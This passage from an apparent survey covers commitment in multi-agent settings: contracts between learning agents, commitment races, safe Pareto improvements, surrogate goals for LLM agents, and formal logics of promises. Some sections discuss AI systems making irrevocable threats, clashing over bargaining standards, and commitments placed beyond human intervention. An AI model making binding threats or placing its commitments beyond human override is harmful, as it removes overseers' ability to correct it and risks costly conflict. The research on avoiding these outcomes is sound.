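| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 4.9, 1.1 | 4.5, 0.5 |
| **Row defects** | 0.5, 4.5 | 1, 1 |

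Cooperation is dominant for both under this contract. Column can therefore expect 1.1 from accepting and 1 from rejecting, and accepts.

Haupt and colleagues prove that, if the agents can observe the full state and have a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame perfect equilibrium produces the highest possible total reward. This is a stronger result than Yamada's or Geffner's, which show only that good equilibria exist. In the two-player case, the order of moves explains the difference. Column decides alone, knowing what will follow, so the players can't get stuck rejecting a good contract because each expects the other to reject it. When several players vote at once on which contract to use, as in the setup of Tewolde and colleagues, it is still an equilibrium for everyone to reject every contract and defect.

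Haupt and colleagues also show that a richer set of contracts leads to higher total reward, even when agents can see only part of the state. But agents that learn by trial and error take longer to find good contracts in a larger set. An agent that hasn't yet learned how to behave under a contract may also reject one that would have benefited it. To ease these problems, the researchers drew on techniques for learning several objectives at once to develop a training method. They tested it in simple games with one move each and in longer simulations of traffic, pollution management and the use of a shared resource.

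These agents learned in purpose-built environments, and the contracts came from a set the researchers had defined. Later work uses agents that run on language models, starting with *Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas* (Yocum, 2024). Tewolde and colleagues have since had such agents write the contracts themselves.

### Who gets the surplus?

Mutual cooperation is worth 4 more in total than mutual defection, and in the example above Row takes almost all of that gain. If Row could count on Column to accept when indifferent, Row would take exactly 5 and leave Column 1. Judged only by the total payoff, the mechanism would look completely successful, but Tewolde and colleagues describe this inequality as the tradeoff for ruling out inefficient outcomes.

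Small steps allow any division of the 6 in which both players get more than 1, which creates a new disagreement. Both players would rather settle than fail, but each prefers a different settlement, like the couple choosing between the opera and the prize fight. Geffner and colleagues suggest fixing a default for when the players can't agree, such as splitting the gain equally or in proportion to what each would have had anyway. Somebody still has to choose the default, and these two rules give different answers in a lopsided game.

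Bargaining can produce a division without a default. In *Non-cooperative Bargaining for Side Payments Contract*, Okada (2018) lets players decide whether to take part in negotiations, since a player may hope to stay away and benefit from a contract that the others sign. A player's absence leads to renegotiation in the next round, with the existing contract still in force. If the talks are unlikely to break off between rounds, there is an efficient equilibrium in which everybody takes part immediately and agrees on Nash's bargaining solution, which gives each player 3 in the running game.

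Learning agents might also reach fairer terms if training rewards fairness. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025) studied agents trained in a social dilemma where a principal offers contracts to several others, and found that a concern for fairness can lead to stable and fair contracts.

### When payoff can't change hands

All of these divisions rely on one player receiving the full value of what the other gives up, which often doesn't happen. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of someone emotionally attached to an object that would be worth much less to anybody else.

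Suppose the recipient of a payment gets only 80% of what it cost the payer. Under the first contract of this section, which rewarded each player for cooperating, each reward must now cost the payer at least 2.5 to be worth 2 to the recipient. If both cooperate, each pays 2.5 and receives 2, so each ends up with 2.5 instead of 3. At 50%, each would pay 4 to receive 2 and end up with 1, the same as if both had defected.

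A better contract charges only a player who defects against a cooperator. Neither player pays when both cooperate, so it doesn't matter how much of the payment would be lost. But the threat of a charge can't replace actual compensation. In the game with A and B, Column gets −3 if both play B, and threatening Row with a loss of any size won't make that outcome worthwhile for Column.

Goods can also be worth more to the recipient than to the giver. In *Contingent Transfers as an Incentive for Cooperation in Noncooperative Games*, Dubey and Sahi (2024) study players who promise each other commodities, rather than payoff, that depend on the game's outcome. Such promises can make everyone better off than in the original equilibrium, but they may support what Dubey and Sahi call an "embarrassingly large" set of equilibria, as repetition does in the folk theorem.

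## When does the power to commit make agents worse off?

In Chicken, a driver who visibly gives up the option of yielding gets 5, because the other driver's best response is then to yield and get 2. Both drivers therefore want to commit first. If each commits before seeing what the other has done, neither can yield, and both get 0.

Rational drivers may take this risk even if they understand it perfectly. Suppose each driver can either commit straight away to holding firm or wait. A driver who waits sees whether the other has committed, and yields if so. If both wait, assume they play the symmetric equilibrium of ordinary Chicken, in which each yields half the time and expects 2.5. If the other driver commits straight away with probability *q*, a driver expects 5(1 − *q*) from committing and 2*q* + 2.5(1 − *q*) from waiting. The two are equal when *q* is 5/9, so each driver commits with that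 probability in the symmetric equilibrium of the larger game.

| | Nobody can commit | Both can commit |
|---|---|---|
| Each driver expects | 2.5 | 2.22 |
| Chance that both hold firm | 25% | 36% |

Both drivers would be better off if neither could commit. But if only one publicly gave up this power, that driver would get only 2, because the other could then commit without risk.

The clash happens because neither driver sees the other's commitment in time. Dafoe and colleagues note that this is less likely when players commit by taking hard-to-reverse actions in sequence. But in Chicken, both drivers want to commit first.

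### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that this is a general hazard for "consequentialists", meaning agents that choose entirely by expected consequences. Such agents don't care how their options came about, for instance whether somebody else's malice produced them. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A consequentialist gives in to a credible threat if resisting would cost more, unless it has a reputation to protect.
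2. It also makes threats when it expects the victim to give in and not retaliate.
3. An agent that commits first can therefore largely control one that learns of the commitment before making its own.
4. So each agent wants to commit before it learns what the others have committed to.
5. Thinking about the others is one way of learning about them, so each agent is under pressure to commit before it has thought for long.
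6. Agents that commit in ignorance of each other may lock in commitments that clash.

"First" doesn't refer to clock time. An agent that works out on Tuesday what another will commit to on Friday has already come second.

One defence is to ignore threats on principle. In Chicken, a driver could commit never to yield to anyone who has committed to hold firm. Anyone who learns of this policy before committing has nothing to gain by holding firm. But if the other driver has already committed without knowing about it, both get 0. The defence is itself a commitment, so it too works best if made early.

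Committing to resist threats requires a definition of a threat. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullying but define it slightly differently. One thinks it is bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to get. Because of this difference, they end up at war when they meet years later.

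### Two fair demands that don't fit together

To see how much these two standards can differ, suppose Row and Column have 12 acres to divide. Row can farm all of them, but Column can farm only 6. Each acre is worth 1 to whoever farms it, and neither gets anything without an agreement.

| | Row | Column |
|---|---|---|
| Nash bargaining solution | 6 | 6 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | 8 | 4 |
| What each demands under the standard that favours it | 8 | 6 |

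The demands add up to 14 acres. If both players have committed to refuse anything less, they get 0 each, although either standard would have given both of them something.

The commitment folk theorem doesn't rule this out. Each of these divisions can be an equilibrium, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that Row and Column will choose devices belonging to the same one. Devices that name different plans play their fallbacks, so a mismatch triggers the same punishments that make each plan an equilibrium. In Chicken, the fallback is to hold firm. If Row's device names the plan in which Column yields, and Column's names the plan in which Row yields, both hold firm and get 0.

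Players can reach such an outcome even if each chooses sensibly given what they believe. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give the example of two people whose AI assistants have to agree on a meeting time. The first slot is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, the second reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, the two don't meet and both get 0.

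Suppose two people each submit a program to choose a time for their meeting. Each thinks the other's program will probably demand its owner's favourite slot but give way to a program that always insists. The best reply is a program that always insists, so both submit one and the meeting never takes place. This is a "subjective equilibrium", in which each program is the best choice given its owner's beliefs, but those beliefs may be wrong.

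### Would intelligent agents avoid the race?

Kokotajlo argues that even agents clever enough to see the danger may choose bad commitments, because each gains by committing sooner, when it knows less, even though all would benefit from learning more first. The drivers above, for example, foresee the possible crash and still commit more than half the time.

A second objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. Kokotajlo answers that they are more common where nobody keeps order, and that people can't easily bind themselves for life, whereas an AI system might do so by altering its own code. An AI system might also be harder to retaliate against and have less reason to care about its reputation. Another objection is that an agent rash enough to join such a race would be too foolish to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo replies only that we should hope so but not count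 on it. He describes the post's claims as weakly held.

Superintelligent AI might find a way to avoid commitment races, but nobody has shown how. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a forum post, argued that an agent can resist the influence of others by not simulating them until it has committed. Its author withdrew the argument within days, after finding a potentially fatal flaw, but still hoped the proposal could stop a small overlap between demands from escalating into disaster.

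Refusing demands that seem unfair only some of the time can reduce the damage. Suppose Row proposes to take 8 acres and leave Column 4, and Column thinks 6 each is fair. If Column accepts with a probability just under 3/4, Row expects just under 6 acres and so gains nothing by asking for 8 instead of 6. If Row sincerely believes that 8 is fair, they still reach a deal almost three times in four. But Column's policy deters Row only if Row knows about it before committing. If Row has already committed, expecting a softer opponent, Row will still make the demand.

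### Safe Pareto improvements

Players who can't agree on who should win may still be able to make fighting less harmful. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) considers players who have delegates play a game for them. The players trust their delegates' judgement but can't say how likely each outcome is. They can change the delegates' instructions before play begins. A change is a safe Pareto improvement if it is certain to leave every player at least as well off as the original instructions would have, however the delegates would have played.

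In their example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert. Each appoints an envoy to decide whether to raise an army and whether to demand the desert. If only one country has an army, it invades the other, gaining 5 while the victim loses 5. Staying unarmed is therefore strictly dominated, so by default both envoys raise armies. The countries can instead tell their envoys to stay unarmed and choose only whether to demand the desert or give it up.

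| | Both armed (default) | Both unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The countries also tell the envoys to treat the outcome where both demand the desert as if it were still worth −3 to each country. The envoys then face the same payoffs as before under different labels, so they should make the same choices. If they would have gone to war, they now make rival demands without armies, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. In every other case, the countries get what they would have got anyway.

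The pretence matters because if the envoys counted rival demands at their true value of 1, demanding the desert would be dominant and both would always do it. A country whose envoy would have won 2 would then get only 1, so the change would no longer be safe.

The instructions must also be conditional, because if one country disarmed unilaterally, the other could invade. Each country tells its envoy to follow the new instructions only if the other envoy has matching ones, and otherwise to raise an army and demand the desert. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that programs of this kind can support any safe Pareto improvement in equilibrium if the default gives each player at least their secured payoff.

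The argument needs two assumptions about the delegates. First, they never choose strictly dominated actions, and removing those actions doesn't change what they do. Second, they play games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption is more doubtful if labels influence people's choices. An envoy who knows that no war can follow may find it easier to demand the desert, even if instructed to treat the result as a war.

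Sometimes one player can make such a change alone. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed an early version in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it a "surrogate goal" the following year. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob gives his AI agent the additional goal of caring as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the adverts. Alice is then just as likely to get her way by threatening to burn the money. If the agent refuses and she burns it, Bob loses nothing.

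Alice has to believe that the agent really cares. She also has no reason to switch to the harmless threat unless Bob makes his agent a little less likely to give in to the original threat.

Oesterheld and colleagues tried to give language models this goal and tested them on 101 scenarios. Fine-tuning a model and using a three-step procedure both worked much better than simply instructing it. In the three-step procedure, the model detects a harmless threat, rewrites it as the ordinary threat it replaces, and responds to the rewritten version in a separate context. This procedure had the fewest side effects. The tests measured whether the models responded to the two kinds of threat in the same way, but not whether anyone making a threat would trust them to.

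### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues extend safe Pareto improvements to players who do have probabilities in mind and submit programs that can read each other. Each program contains a default program and a rule for improving on inefficient outcomes. It computes what the two defaults would do against each other. If the result is inefficient and both rules give the same improvement, the programs carry it out; otherwise they play their defaults. In the meeting example, both programs could replace any clash with the third slot, so each person would get 1 instead of 0.

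DiGiovanni and colleagues show that being willing to renegotiate, which a player might worry looks weak, never lowers the player's expected payoff if the player is certain that others won't punish it. Not punishing it means that when two programs fail to renegotiate, each treats the other exactly as it would have treated the other's default.

Players could still propose different improvements and again fail to agree. To avoid this, each program can announce a set of improvements it would accept, and a fixed rule then picks an efficient outcome from those in both sets, much as the arbiter did with the offers in Rosenschein and Genesereth's work. Each program's set can depend on the other program. If it couldn't, a player who added a modest compromise to reach agreement with stubborn opponents might end up with that compromise even against an opponent who would have accepted something better.

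The main result is that each player is willing to use a program that, if the other does the same, guarantees each of them at least their own lowest payoff in any efficient outcome. The result also assumes that opponents won't respond to the additional offers by withdrawing others that the player would have preferred. In the meeting example, each player is guaranteed at least 1.

The guarantee can be worth much less. For the 12 acres, it is 6 for Row and 0 for Column, because some efficient division leaves Column with nothing. If both could farm all 12 acres, the guarantee would be 0 each, no better than having no agreement. The guarantee would help more if failing to agree meant war.

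A safe Pareto improvement is also safe only compared with what the *same* defaults would have produced, and players may choose different defaults once a clash is less harmful. In the meeting example, a person whose program gives way gets 1. With renegotiation, a person whose program clashes also gets 1, so neither has any reason to give way. They may then get 1 each when, without renegotiation, one would have given way and they would have got 3 and 1.

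### When others can predict the response

Threats are more attractive to someone who can predict how the victim will respond. Suppose an extorter can commit to a threat, gains 2 from a victim who gives in, and loses 1 by carrying out the threat against a victim who doesn't. If the extorter can't predict who will give in, making threats is profitable only if more than a third of victims do. An extorter who can predict this threatens only those who will give in, so never has to carry out a threat. Extortion is then profitable even if very few people give in, though people who reliably refuse are safe.

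Extorters also benefit from credible promises. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that ransomware is more effective if the hacker can commit to restoring the victim's data after payment.

Prediction can also build trust. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to simulate the other and learn exactly what it will do. In one example, Alice could let a company's AI invest her $100,000. If the AI cooperates, Alice and the company each gain $25,000, but it could steal everything. Without simulation, she keeps her money in the bank. If she can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI, there is an equilibrium in which she simulates it five times in six and otherwise invests without checking, while the company has it try to steal only 7% of the time. She then gains $16,250 on average and the company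 gains $25,000.

But the ability to simulate can hurt both players. Suppose Alice and Bob could start a business worth 100 to each of them, after which Bob would put his share into a password-protected account. Alice would never risk prison by guessing the password. But if she can easily simulate Bob choosing it, she will steal his money. Bob foresees this and refuses to start the business. Alice would like to promise not to simulate him, but in this game she has no way to make that promise binding.

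In Chicken, predicting the other player's move is a disadvantage. If Column is sure to simulate Row, Row can plan to hold firm, knowing that Column will find out and yield. Kovařík and colleagues show that paying Column to simulate removes the equilibrium in which Row yields, which would have given Column 5, and the one in which the drivers choose at random, which would have given Column 2.5. Column is left with 2. This is step 3 of the commitment races argument, with Row's predictability in place of a commitment.

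Their model assumes that the simulating player always acts in its own best interest given what it learns, so it can't carry out a threat that would hurt itself. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) considers agents that watch simulations of themselves playing and can't tell whether they are in a simulation too. These agents can sustain cooperation by threatening to answer any defection with permanent defection. The same threat can also support unfair terms, such as requiring one agent to accept occasional exploitation. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, a player who is exploited one time in ten and otherwise gets 3 averages 2.7. The player accepts these terms because 2.7 is still much better than the 1 it would get under mutual defection.

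### Promises that no longer make sense

A binding promise can also turn out badly when it has to be kept in circumstances nobody foresaw. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* mentions the restaurant chain Red Lobster, whose bankruptcy some people have blamed on its endless shrimp offer. Written contracts have the same weakness, and *Conditional Recall* (2025) names incomplete terms and costly enforcement as their main problems.

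Suppose Row and Column sign a contract to cooperate, but with probability ε an emergency reduces Row's payoff for cooperating from 3 to −17. If the contract allows no exit, Row's expected payoff is 3 − 20ε, which is less than the 1 from mutual defection when ε is above 0.1.

A limited penalty for breaking the contract would solve this. Suppose that a player who defects against a cooperator must pay the other 3. In ordinary times, Row keeps the promise, because defecting would bring only 5 − 3 = 2. In the emergency, Row defects and gets 2 after paying. Column gets 0 plus the payment of 3, the same as if Row had cooperated. An unlimited penalty would not deter ordinary cheating any better, and it would make the emergency much worse.

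### Release and renegotiation

If the contract doesn't name a price for release, the players may be able to negotiate one when the emergency comes. If Row can cancel the promise alone, it doesn't bind Row. If Row needs Column's consent, the promise is still credible, because Column loses 3 if Row defects and won't consent without compensation. In the emergency, Row would pay up to 22 to be released, so both can gain. But Column might demand nearly all of the 22, which is a reason to agree on a price in advance.

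Threats generally don't survive if the other party can release them. If Column could release Row from a commitment to hold firm in Chicken, Column would do so immediately. Once a threat has failed to deter, carrying it out usually hurts both sides, so both would rather cancel it. Giving the other party the power of release therefore preserves promises but makes threats ineffective. It would also prevent the worst outcome of the race to commit, because two drivers who had both committed to hold firm could release each other and return to ordinary Chicken, where each expects 2.5 instead of 0.

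However, cooperation sometimes depends on threats. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the players deter cheating by threatening to defect forever, but after someone cheats, both would prefer to forgive and return to 3 each. If both expect this, a cheater gains 2 and loses nothing later. The players can avoid this problem with a different punishment, in which the cheater must cooperate for one round while the victim defects. The victim gets 5 in that round, so doesn't want to cancel the punishment. The cheater gains 2 at first and loses 3 in the next round, so the punishment deters cheating if the probability of another round is at least 2/3.

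Some threats may work only if they are irrevocable. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. Once triggered, it would have left little chance to stop the attack. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that some commitments may be credible only if no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to delegate those commitments to AI systems. It recommends keeping humans involved in high-stakes decisions and designing systems that can renegotiate fairly and openly.

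The power to cancel helps only if somebody uses it in time. During the Iraq War in 2003, an automated American missile defence system mistakenly targeted a British plane. The operators had one minute to override it but trusted the system, and both people on board died.

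## How do formal logics represent commitments?

Two people must agree on what a promise was and who made it to whom before they can release each other from it or agree on a penalty for breaking it. People rely on memory and written contracts for this. Programs that trade with each other need a record they can reason with, and since about 1990 computer scientists have designed logics to provide one. Each logic is a formal language with exact rules for when its sentences are true and what follows from them. Some of these logics are used to track what one agent owes another and whether it has delivered. Others are used to work out what agents can still bring about once some of them have committed themselves.

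### Intentions and social commitments

Artificial intelligence researchers originally used "commitment" to mean an agent's commitment to its own plans. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque published an influential logical theory of this in 1990. Roughly, an agent that intends something keeps it as a goal until it believes that it has succeeded or that it never will. This rule stops the agent from abandoning its plans on a whim, but gives other agents no say in whether it keeps them. Driver A in the first section was therefore free, under this rule, to speed off and leave B behind.

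When researchers turned to groups of agents, many tried to define commitments between agents in terms of mutual beliefs and intentions. Singh argues in *Commitments in multiagent systems* that this doesn't work. Suppose Bianca offers to sell Alessia a camera. Bianca may be bluffing to keep Alessia away from other sellers, and Alessia may suspect it. They then don't share a belief that Bianca will supply the camera, but Alessia can still complain if she doesn't. Mutual belief is also fragile, because each person must believe that the other believes that the first believes, and so on without end, so a doubt at even the hundredth level would destroy it. Programs whose messages may arrive late generally can't create mutual belief.

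Singh instead treats a commitment as a public relation in which one agent, the debtor, is bound to another, the creditor. The creditor need not be the one who benefits. For example, a shipper can be committed to a merchant to deliver a parcel to a customer.

A commitment exists regardless of what the debtor privately intends. If an airline sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats, it is committed to each of the 120 passengers, but it can't have the goal of boarding them all. If at least 20 people miss the flight, the airline keeps its commitments to everyone who turns up. Otherwise, it compensates those it leaves behind. Similarly, a friend who promises you a lift to the airport and forgets has broken the promise, despite meaning to keep it.

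Commitments also differ from obligations. Somebody can impose an obligation on an agent that has said nothing, but a commitment always arises from something the debtor communicated.

### The life of a commitment

The basic formula comes from Singh, in *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments*. C(*r*, *u*) means that the debtor is committed to the creditor to bring about *u* if *r* holds. An unconditional commitment is the special case C(true, *u*), whose condition always holds. (A parallel formula covers claims. A stock quote, for instance, may be an offer to sell at a price or only a statement of what the price is.)

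In the essay, Singh describes what can happen to a commitment:

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| Create | The debtor makes the commitment, for example by sending an offer |
| Detach | The condition *r* comes true, so the debtor now owes *u* outright |
| Discharge | *u* comes true, so nothing remains to be done |
| Violate | *r* has come true but *u* fails to |
| Cancel | The debtor withdraws the commitment |
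| Release | The creditor lets the debtor off |
| Delegate | The debtor passes the commitment to a new debtor |
| Assign | The creditor passes it to a new creditor |

Debtors can cancel a commitment in this sense at will, so it is not yet a binding promise. The setting in which the debtor made the commitment, such as an online marketplace that can punish sellers, binds the debtor. The marketplace may accept a cancellation if a tsunami destroys the seller's factory and the seller refunds the buyer, but it may expel a seller who cancels because somebody else has offered more.

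### A pharmacy's promise

Singh proposes several postulates, which are rules that the formula might obey. Three of them are the most important. In the formulas, ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and → means "implies".

- Discharge: *u* → ¬C(*r*, *u*). Once *u* is true, no commitment to bring it about is active.
- Partial detachment: C(*r* ∧ *s*, *u*) ∧ *r* → C(*s*, *u*). When part of the condition comes true, the debtor remains committed on the rest of it.
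- Consistency: ¬C(*r*, false). Nobody can be committed to bring about something impossible.

Suppose a pharmacy promises to deliver medicine if the customer shows a prescription and pays. Let *s* mean that the customer has shown the prescription, *p* that the customer has paid, and *d* that the pharmacy has delivered.

1. At first, the pharmacy's commitment is C(*s* ∧ *p*, *d*).
2. The customer shows the prescription. By partial detachment, C(*p*, *d*) now holds, so the pharmacy must deliver if the customer pays.
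3. The customer pays. Partial detachment gives C(true, *d*), and the pharmacy owes the medicine outright.
4. The pharmacy delivers. By discharge, all of these commitments end.

The pharmacy could also discharge its commitment by delivering before the customer pays. The customer would not then owe any money, because the formula binds only the pharmacy. Obliging the customer to pay would require a second commitment, with the customer as debtor.

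The statement *s* means "has shown" rather than "is showing" because a customer who shows the prescription at nine and pays at ten never does both at once, so a condition about current actions would never come true. "Has shown" stays true once it becomes true. Singh calls such statements stable and observes that people who model business processes often assume them without saying so.

Consistency rules out more when combined with another postulate, which says that a debtor committed to *u* and to *v* on the same condition is committed to both together. If the pharmacy were committed both to deliver and not to deliver, it would be committed to a contradiction, which consistency forbids. But the postulates apply to one debtor and one creditor at a time. The airline's 120 commitments are to 120 different people, so they don't combine, and the logic allows them. If one travel agent had bought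 all the tickets, they would combine into a commitment to board 120 people on a plane with 100 seats, which consistency would rule out.

### Deleting a commitment too early

Several earlier systems, including one that Singh had helped design, deleted a conditional commitment C(*r*, *u*) as soon as its condition *r* came true. They followed the rule *r* → ¬C(*r*, *u*). This seems reasonable, since the condition "if the customer pays" is no longer needed after the customer has paid.

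Suppose C(*p*, *d*) holds and the customer pays. Detachment gives C(true, *d*). The deletion rule removes every commitment whose condition holds, and "true" always holds, so the rule also gives ¬C(true, *d*), which means the pharmacy both owes the medicine and does not owe it. More generally, the deletion rule makes unconditional commitments impossible. Singh therefore rejects it and keeps C(*p*, *d*) alongside C(true, *d*), which is harmless because the unconditional commitment already covers the conditional one.

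Two postulates that Singh does accept also conflict. Monotonicity extends a commitment to every stronger condition, so a pharmacy that must deliver if paid must also deliver if paid on a Tuesday. Nonvacuity excludes commitments to bring about something that the condition already guarantees. One stronger condition is "the customer has paid and the pharmacy has delivered". Monotonicity implies a commitment to deliver under that condition, but nonvacuity excludes it. The same argument works for any condition *r* and outcome *u*, so the two postulates together exclude all commitments. The conflict is easily fixed by applying monotonicity only to conditions that don't already guarantee *u*.

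### Why the semantics uses sets of sets

Logics of necessity, belief and obligation usually link each world to a set of accessible worlds. An agent believes something, for example, if it is true in every world accessible from the actual one. A logic of commitment could do the same, with the accessible worlds being those in which the debtor does everything it should.

This conflicts with the discharge postulate, under which nobody is ever committed to something that is already true. A statement that is true everywhere, such as "the pharmacy has delivered or it hasn't", is true in all the linked worlds, so the pharmacy would always be committed to it.

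The second problem arises when a debtor has done only part of what it promised. Suppose a merchant has promised to send goods and a warranty, but has sent only the goods. The commitment to send both is still active. If the merchant sends both in every linked world, then it sends the goods in every linked world, so it would still be committed to sending goods it has already sent. Singh wants a rule under which a commitment to *u* and *v* implies a commitment to *u* only while *u* is not yet true.

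The solution, based on an idea of the logician Krister Segerberg, is to list commitments directly. In the model, a statement is represented by the set of moments at which it is true. For each moment, each debtor and creditor, and each condition, the model contains a list of such sets, which makes the list a set of sets. C(*r*, *u*) is true if the set for *u* is on the list for *r*. (For promises about the future, the list contains sets of periods that end with *u* coming true.)

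Nothing is on a list merely because it follows from something else there. Each postulate is then a separate restriction on the lists, so a designer can adopt one without another. Consistency, for example, means that no list contains the empty set, and discharge means that no list contains a set that includes the present moment. The practical disadvantage is that most software for automatically checking such logics is designed for accessible worlds.

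### Does the creditor have to accept?

The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi holds that a commitment exists only once the creditor has accepted it. Otherwise, a threat would count as a commitment to its victim. In *An Update Semantics for Promises and Other Obligation-Creating Speech Acts*, Kurji (2012) describes a similar case, in which a mother "promises" to cancel the internet service if her child doesn't tidy up. Kurji classes this as a threat because the child doesn't want the service cancelled.

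Singh thinks the debtor's word is enough to create a commitment. A shop's offer, for example, is valid as soon as the shop makes it, and a customer can ignore it for a week and then buy. A creditor who dislikes a commitment, such as a threat, can release the debtor from it. As the previous section explained with Chicken, a threat has no force if its target can cancel it.

Acceptance also fails to screen out unwelcome commitments. Suppose the president of a club commits to all the members that she will punish any treasurer who steals. Bob accepts this along with everyone else and later becomes treasurer. He is now the creditor of a commitment that may be used against him.

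In *A Logical Model of Social Commitment for Agent Communication*, Verdicchio and Colombetti treat a proposal as creating a "precommitment", which can either be cancelled or become a commitment if the other agent accepts it. This addresses one of Singh's complaints, that theories requiring acceptance leave the status of an unanswered offer undefined.

Acceptance does matter when each side is waiting for the other. Suppose Alessia will send goods if Bob pays, and Bob will pay if Alessia sends the goods. With the debtor and creditor written first, these commitments are

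C(Alessia, Bob, pay, goods) and C(Bob, Alessia, goods, pay).

If neither does anything, neither condition comes true and nobody has violated a commitment. Two Prisoner's Dilemma players who have each promised to match the other are in the same position if both defect. Singh gives a formula that avoids the problem:

C(Alessia, Bob, C(Bob, Alessia, goods, pay), goods).

Alessia will send the goods if Bob *commits* to pay on receipt. When Bob makes that commitment, Alessia owes the goods, and when she sends them, Bob owes the money. Her condition refers to Bob's commitment rather than his action, as with the devices in the commitment folk theorem.

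### When is a promise broken?

Singh's logic has no deadlines. A pharmacy that has taken the money but not delivered may still deliver tomorrow, so it isn't obvious when the pharmacy has broken its promise.

Verdicchio and Colombetti treat time as a tree that branches towards the future. A commitment is fulfilled at a given moment if its content is true on every branch that is still open, violated if it is false on every one, and pending otherwise. In their example, an agent commits itself at four in the afternoon to the claim that it will rain until midnight. At six it is still raining, so the commitment is pending. If the rain stops at 6:01, the commitment is violated then. If it doesn't stop, the commitment is fulfilled at midnight. By the same test, "I will deliver" is not violated while delivery remains possible, but "I will deliver by Friday" can be violated on Friday night.

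Lorini (2013), in *Temporal STIT logic and its application to normative reasoning*, defines commitment through action. The logic belongs to a family named after the phrase "seeing to it that". The formula [*i*]φ means that agent *i* sees to it that φ, regardless of what the others do. Lorini adds a special statement *v*, which is true whenever *i* is failing in its commitments to *j*. Agent *i* is committed to *j* to ensure φ when

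□(¬F\*[*i*]φ → G\**v*) ∧ ¬[*i*]φ.

Here □ means "whatever course events take from here", F\* means "now or at some later time", and G\* means "now and forever". So on any course of events where *i* never sees to it that φ, *i* wrongs *j* forever. The last part adds the condition that *i* isn't already seeing to it that φ.

For example, a researcher who agrees to review articles for a conference becomes committed to its programme chair. The researcher wrongs the chair in every course of events where no review ever arrives. A review that arrives ten years late would still satisfy the definition, because Lorini leaves deadlines to later work.

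The definition uses accessible worlds and still handles discharge correctly, because its last part ends the commitment once the debtor acts. Singh's sets of sets are therefore not the only solution. But Lorini also states as a theorem that a commitment to ensure two things implies a commitment to ensure each. If one of the two is trivially true, this would imply a commitment to something trivial, which another of Lorini's theorems correctly excludes. Because of the definition's last part, the implication needs Singh's proviso that the debtor isn't already doing the thing in question.

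Another difficulty is that *v* records that *i* is failing *j*, but not which promise *i* is failing to keep. Suppose the researcher has promised the chair something impossible, and so will wrong the chair forever, whatever happens. Then the researcher wrongs the chair forever in every course of events in which the researcher never paints the chair's house. By the definition, the researcher is therefore committed to painting the house. Singh's consistency postulate would have ruled out the impossible promise.

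Lorini's commitments also persist. If *i* is committed now, at some later time *i* will either perform or still be committed. Cohen and Levesque's intentions persist in a similar way, but the agent's own beliefs determine when it drops them, whereas only performance ends Lorini's commitments. In reality, the chair could give the articles to another reviewer, and Lorini acknowledges that the theorem assumes this doesn't happen.

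### Promises before obligations

The logics so far treat a promise as creating something like a debt. Bergstra and Burgess (2008), in *A static Theory of Promises*, disagree. They define a promise as an intention that an agent has made known to at least one other agent, and they try to explain it without relying on obligation. They use "commitment" for a private decision, which is close to the older meaning in artificial intelligence and nearly the opposite of Singh's.

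A promise in their theory has a promiser, a promisee, a body that describes what is promised, and a scope, which is the set of agents who know about it. The promisee can be outside the scope. If you tell a friend that you will throw Anna a surprise party, you have made a promise to Anna that she knows nothing about. The theory also covers objects, without assuming that they can think. For example, the coloured bands on a resistor express a promise that its resistance is within 5% of 500 ohms.

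Bergstra and Burgess have several arguments for starting with promises:

- An agent knows what it has itself promised and can check whether its promises fit together. Obligations come from many sources, and the agent who is under them may be unable to resolve a conflict.
- Some promises are lies, and others concern the past ("I promise that I fed the cat"). It is hard to explain either as an obligation to do something.
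- Imposing an obligation on an agent doesn't make it comply. A lawgiver who wants compliance would do better to obtain a promise and persuade the agent to mean it.

The first argument is weaker than it seems, because the overbooked airline has made conflicting promises, although it can at least detect the conflict by counting its tickets.

Kurji points out that "I will pick you up at the airport" and "I promise that I will pick you up at the airport" announce the same intention, but only the second gives the listener a moral claim on the speaker. Bergstra and Burgess's definition loses this distinction because it counts both as promises. The distinction hardly matters to an engineer who wants to know how a component will behave, but it matters to a listener whom the speaker fails to pick up.

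### Joint commitments

Promises within a group are hard to reduce to promises between pairs. *A Dynamic Deontic Simplicial Logic for Joint Commitments* (Cignarale and Rincon Galeana, 2026) represents group promises with simplicial complexes, which are shapes made of points, lines, triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts. Each point stands for one agent's individual commitments. A line between two points means that the two agents are jointly committed, and a filled triangle means that three are.

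Alex invites Baldo and Carla to a party through a group chat. Baldo says yes. What Carla does determines the shape:

| What happens | Shape | Joint commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Carla says no | a filled triangle | all three, to Alex and Baldo attending and Carla staying away |
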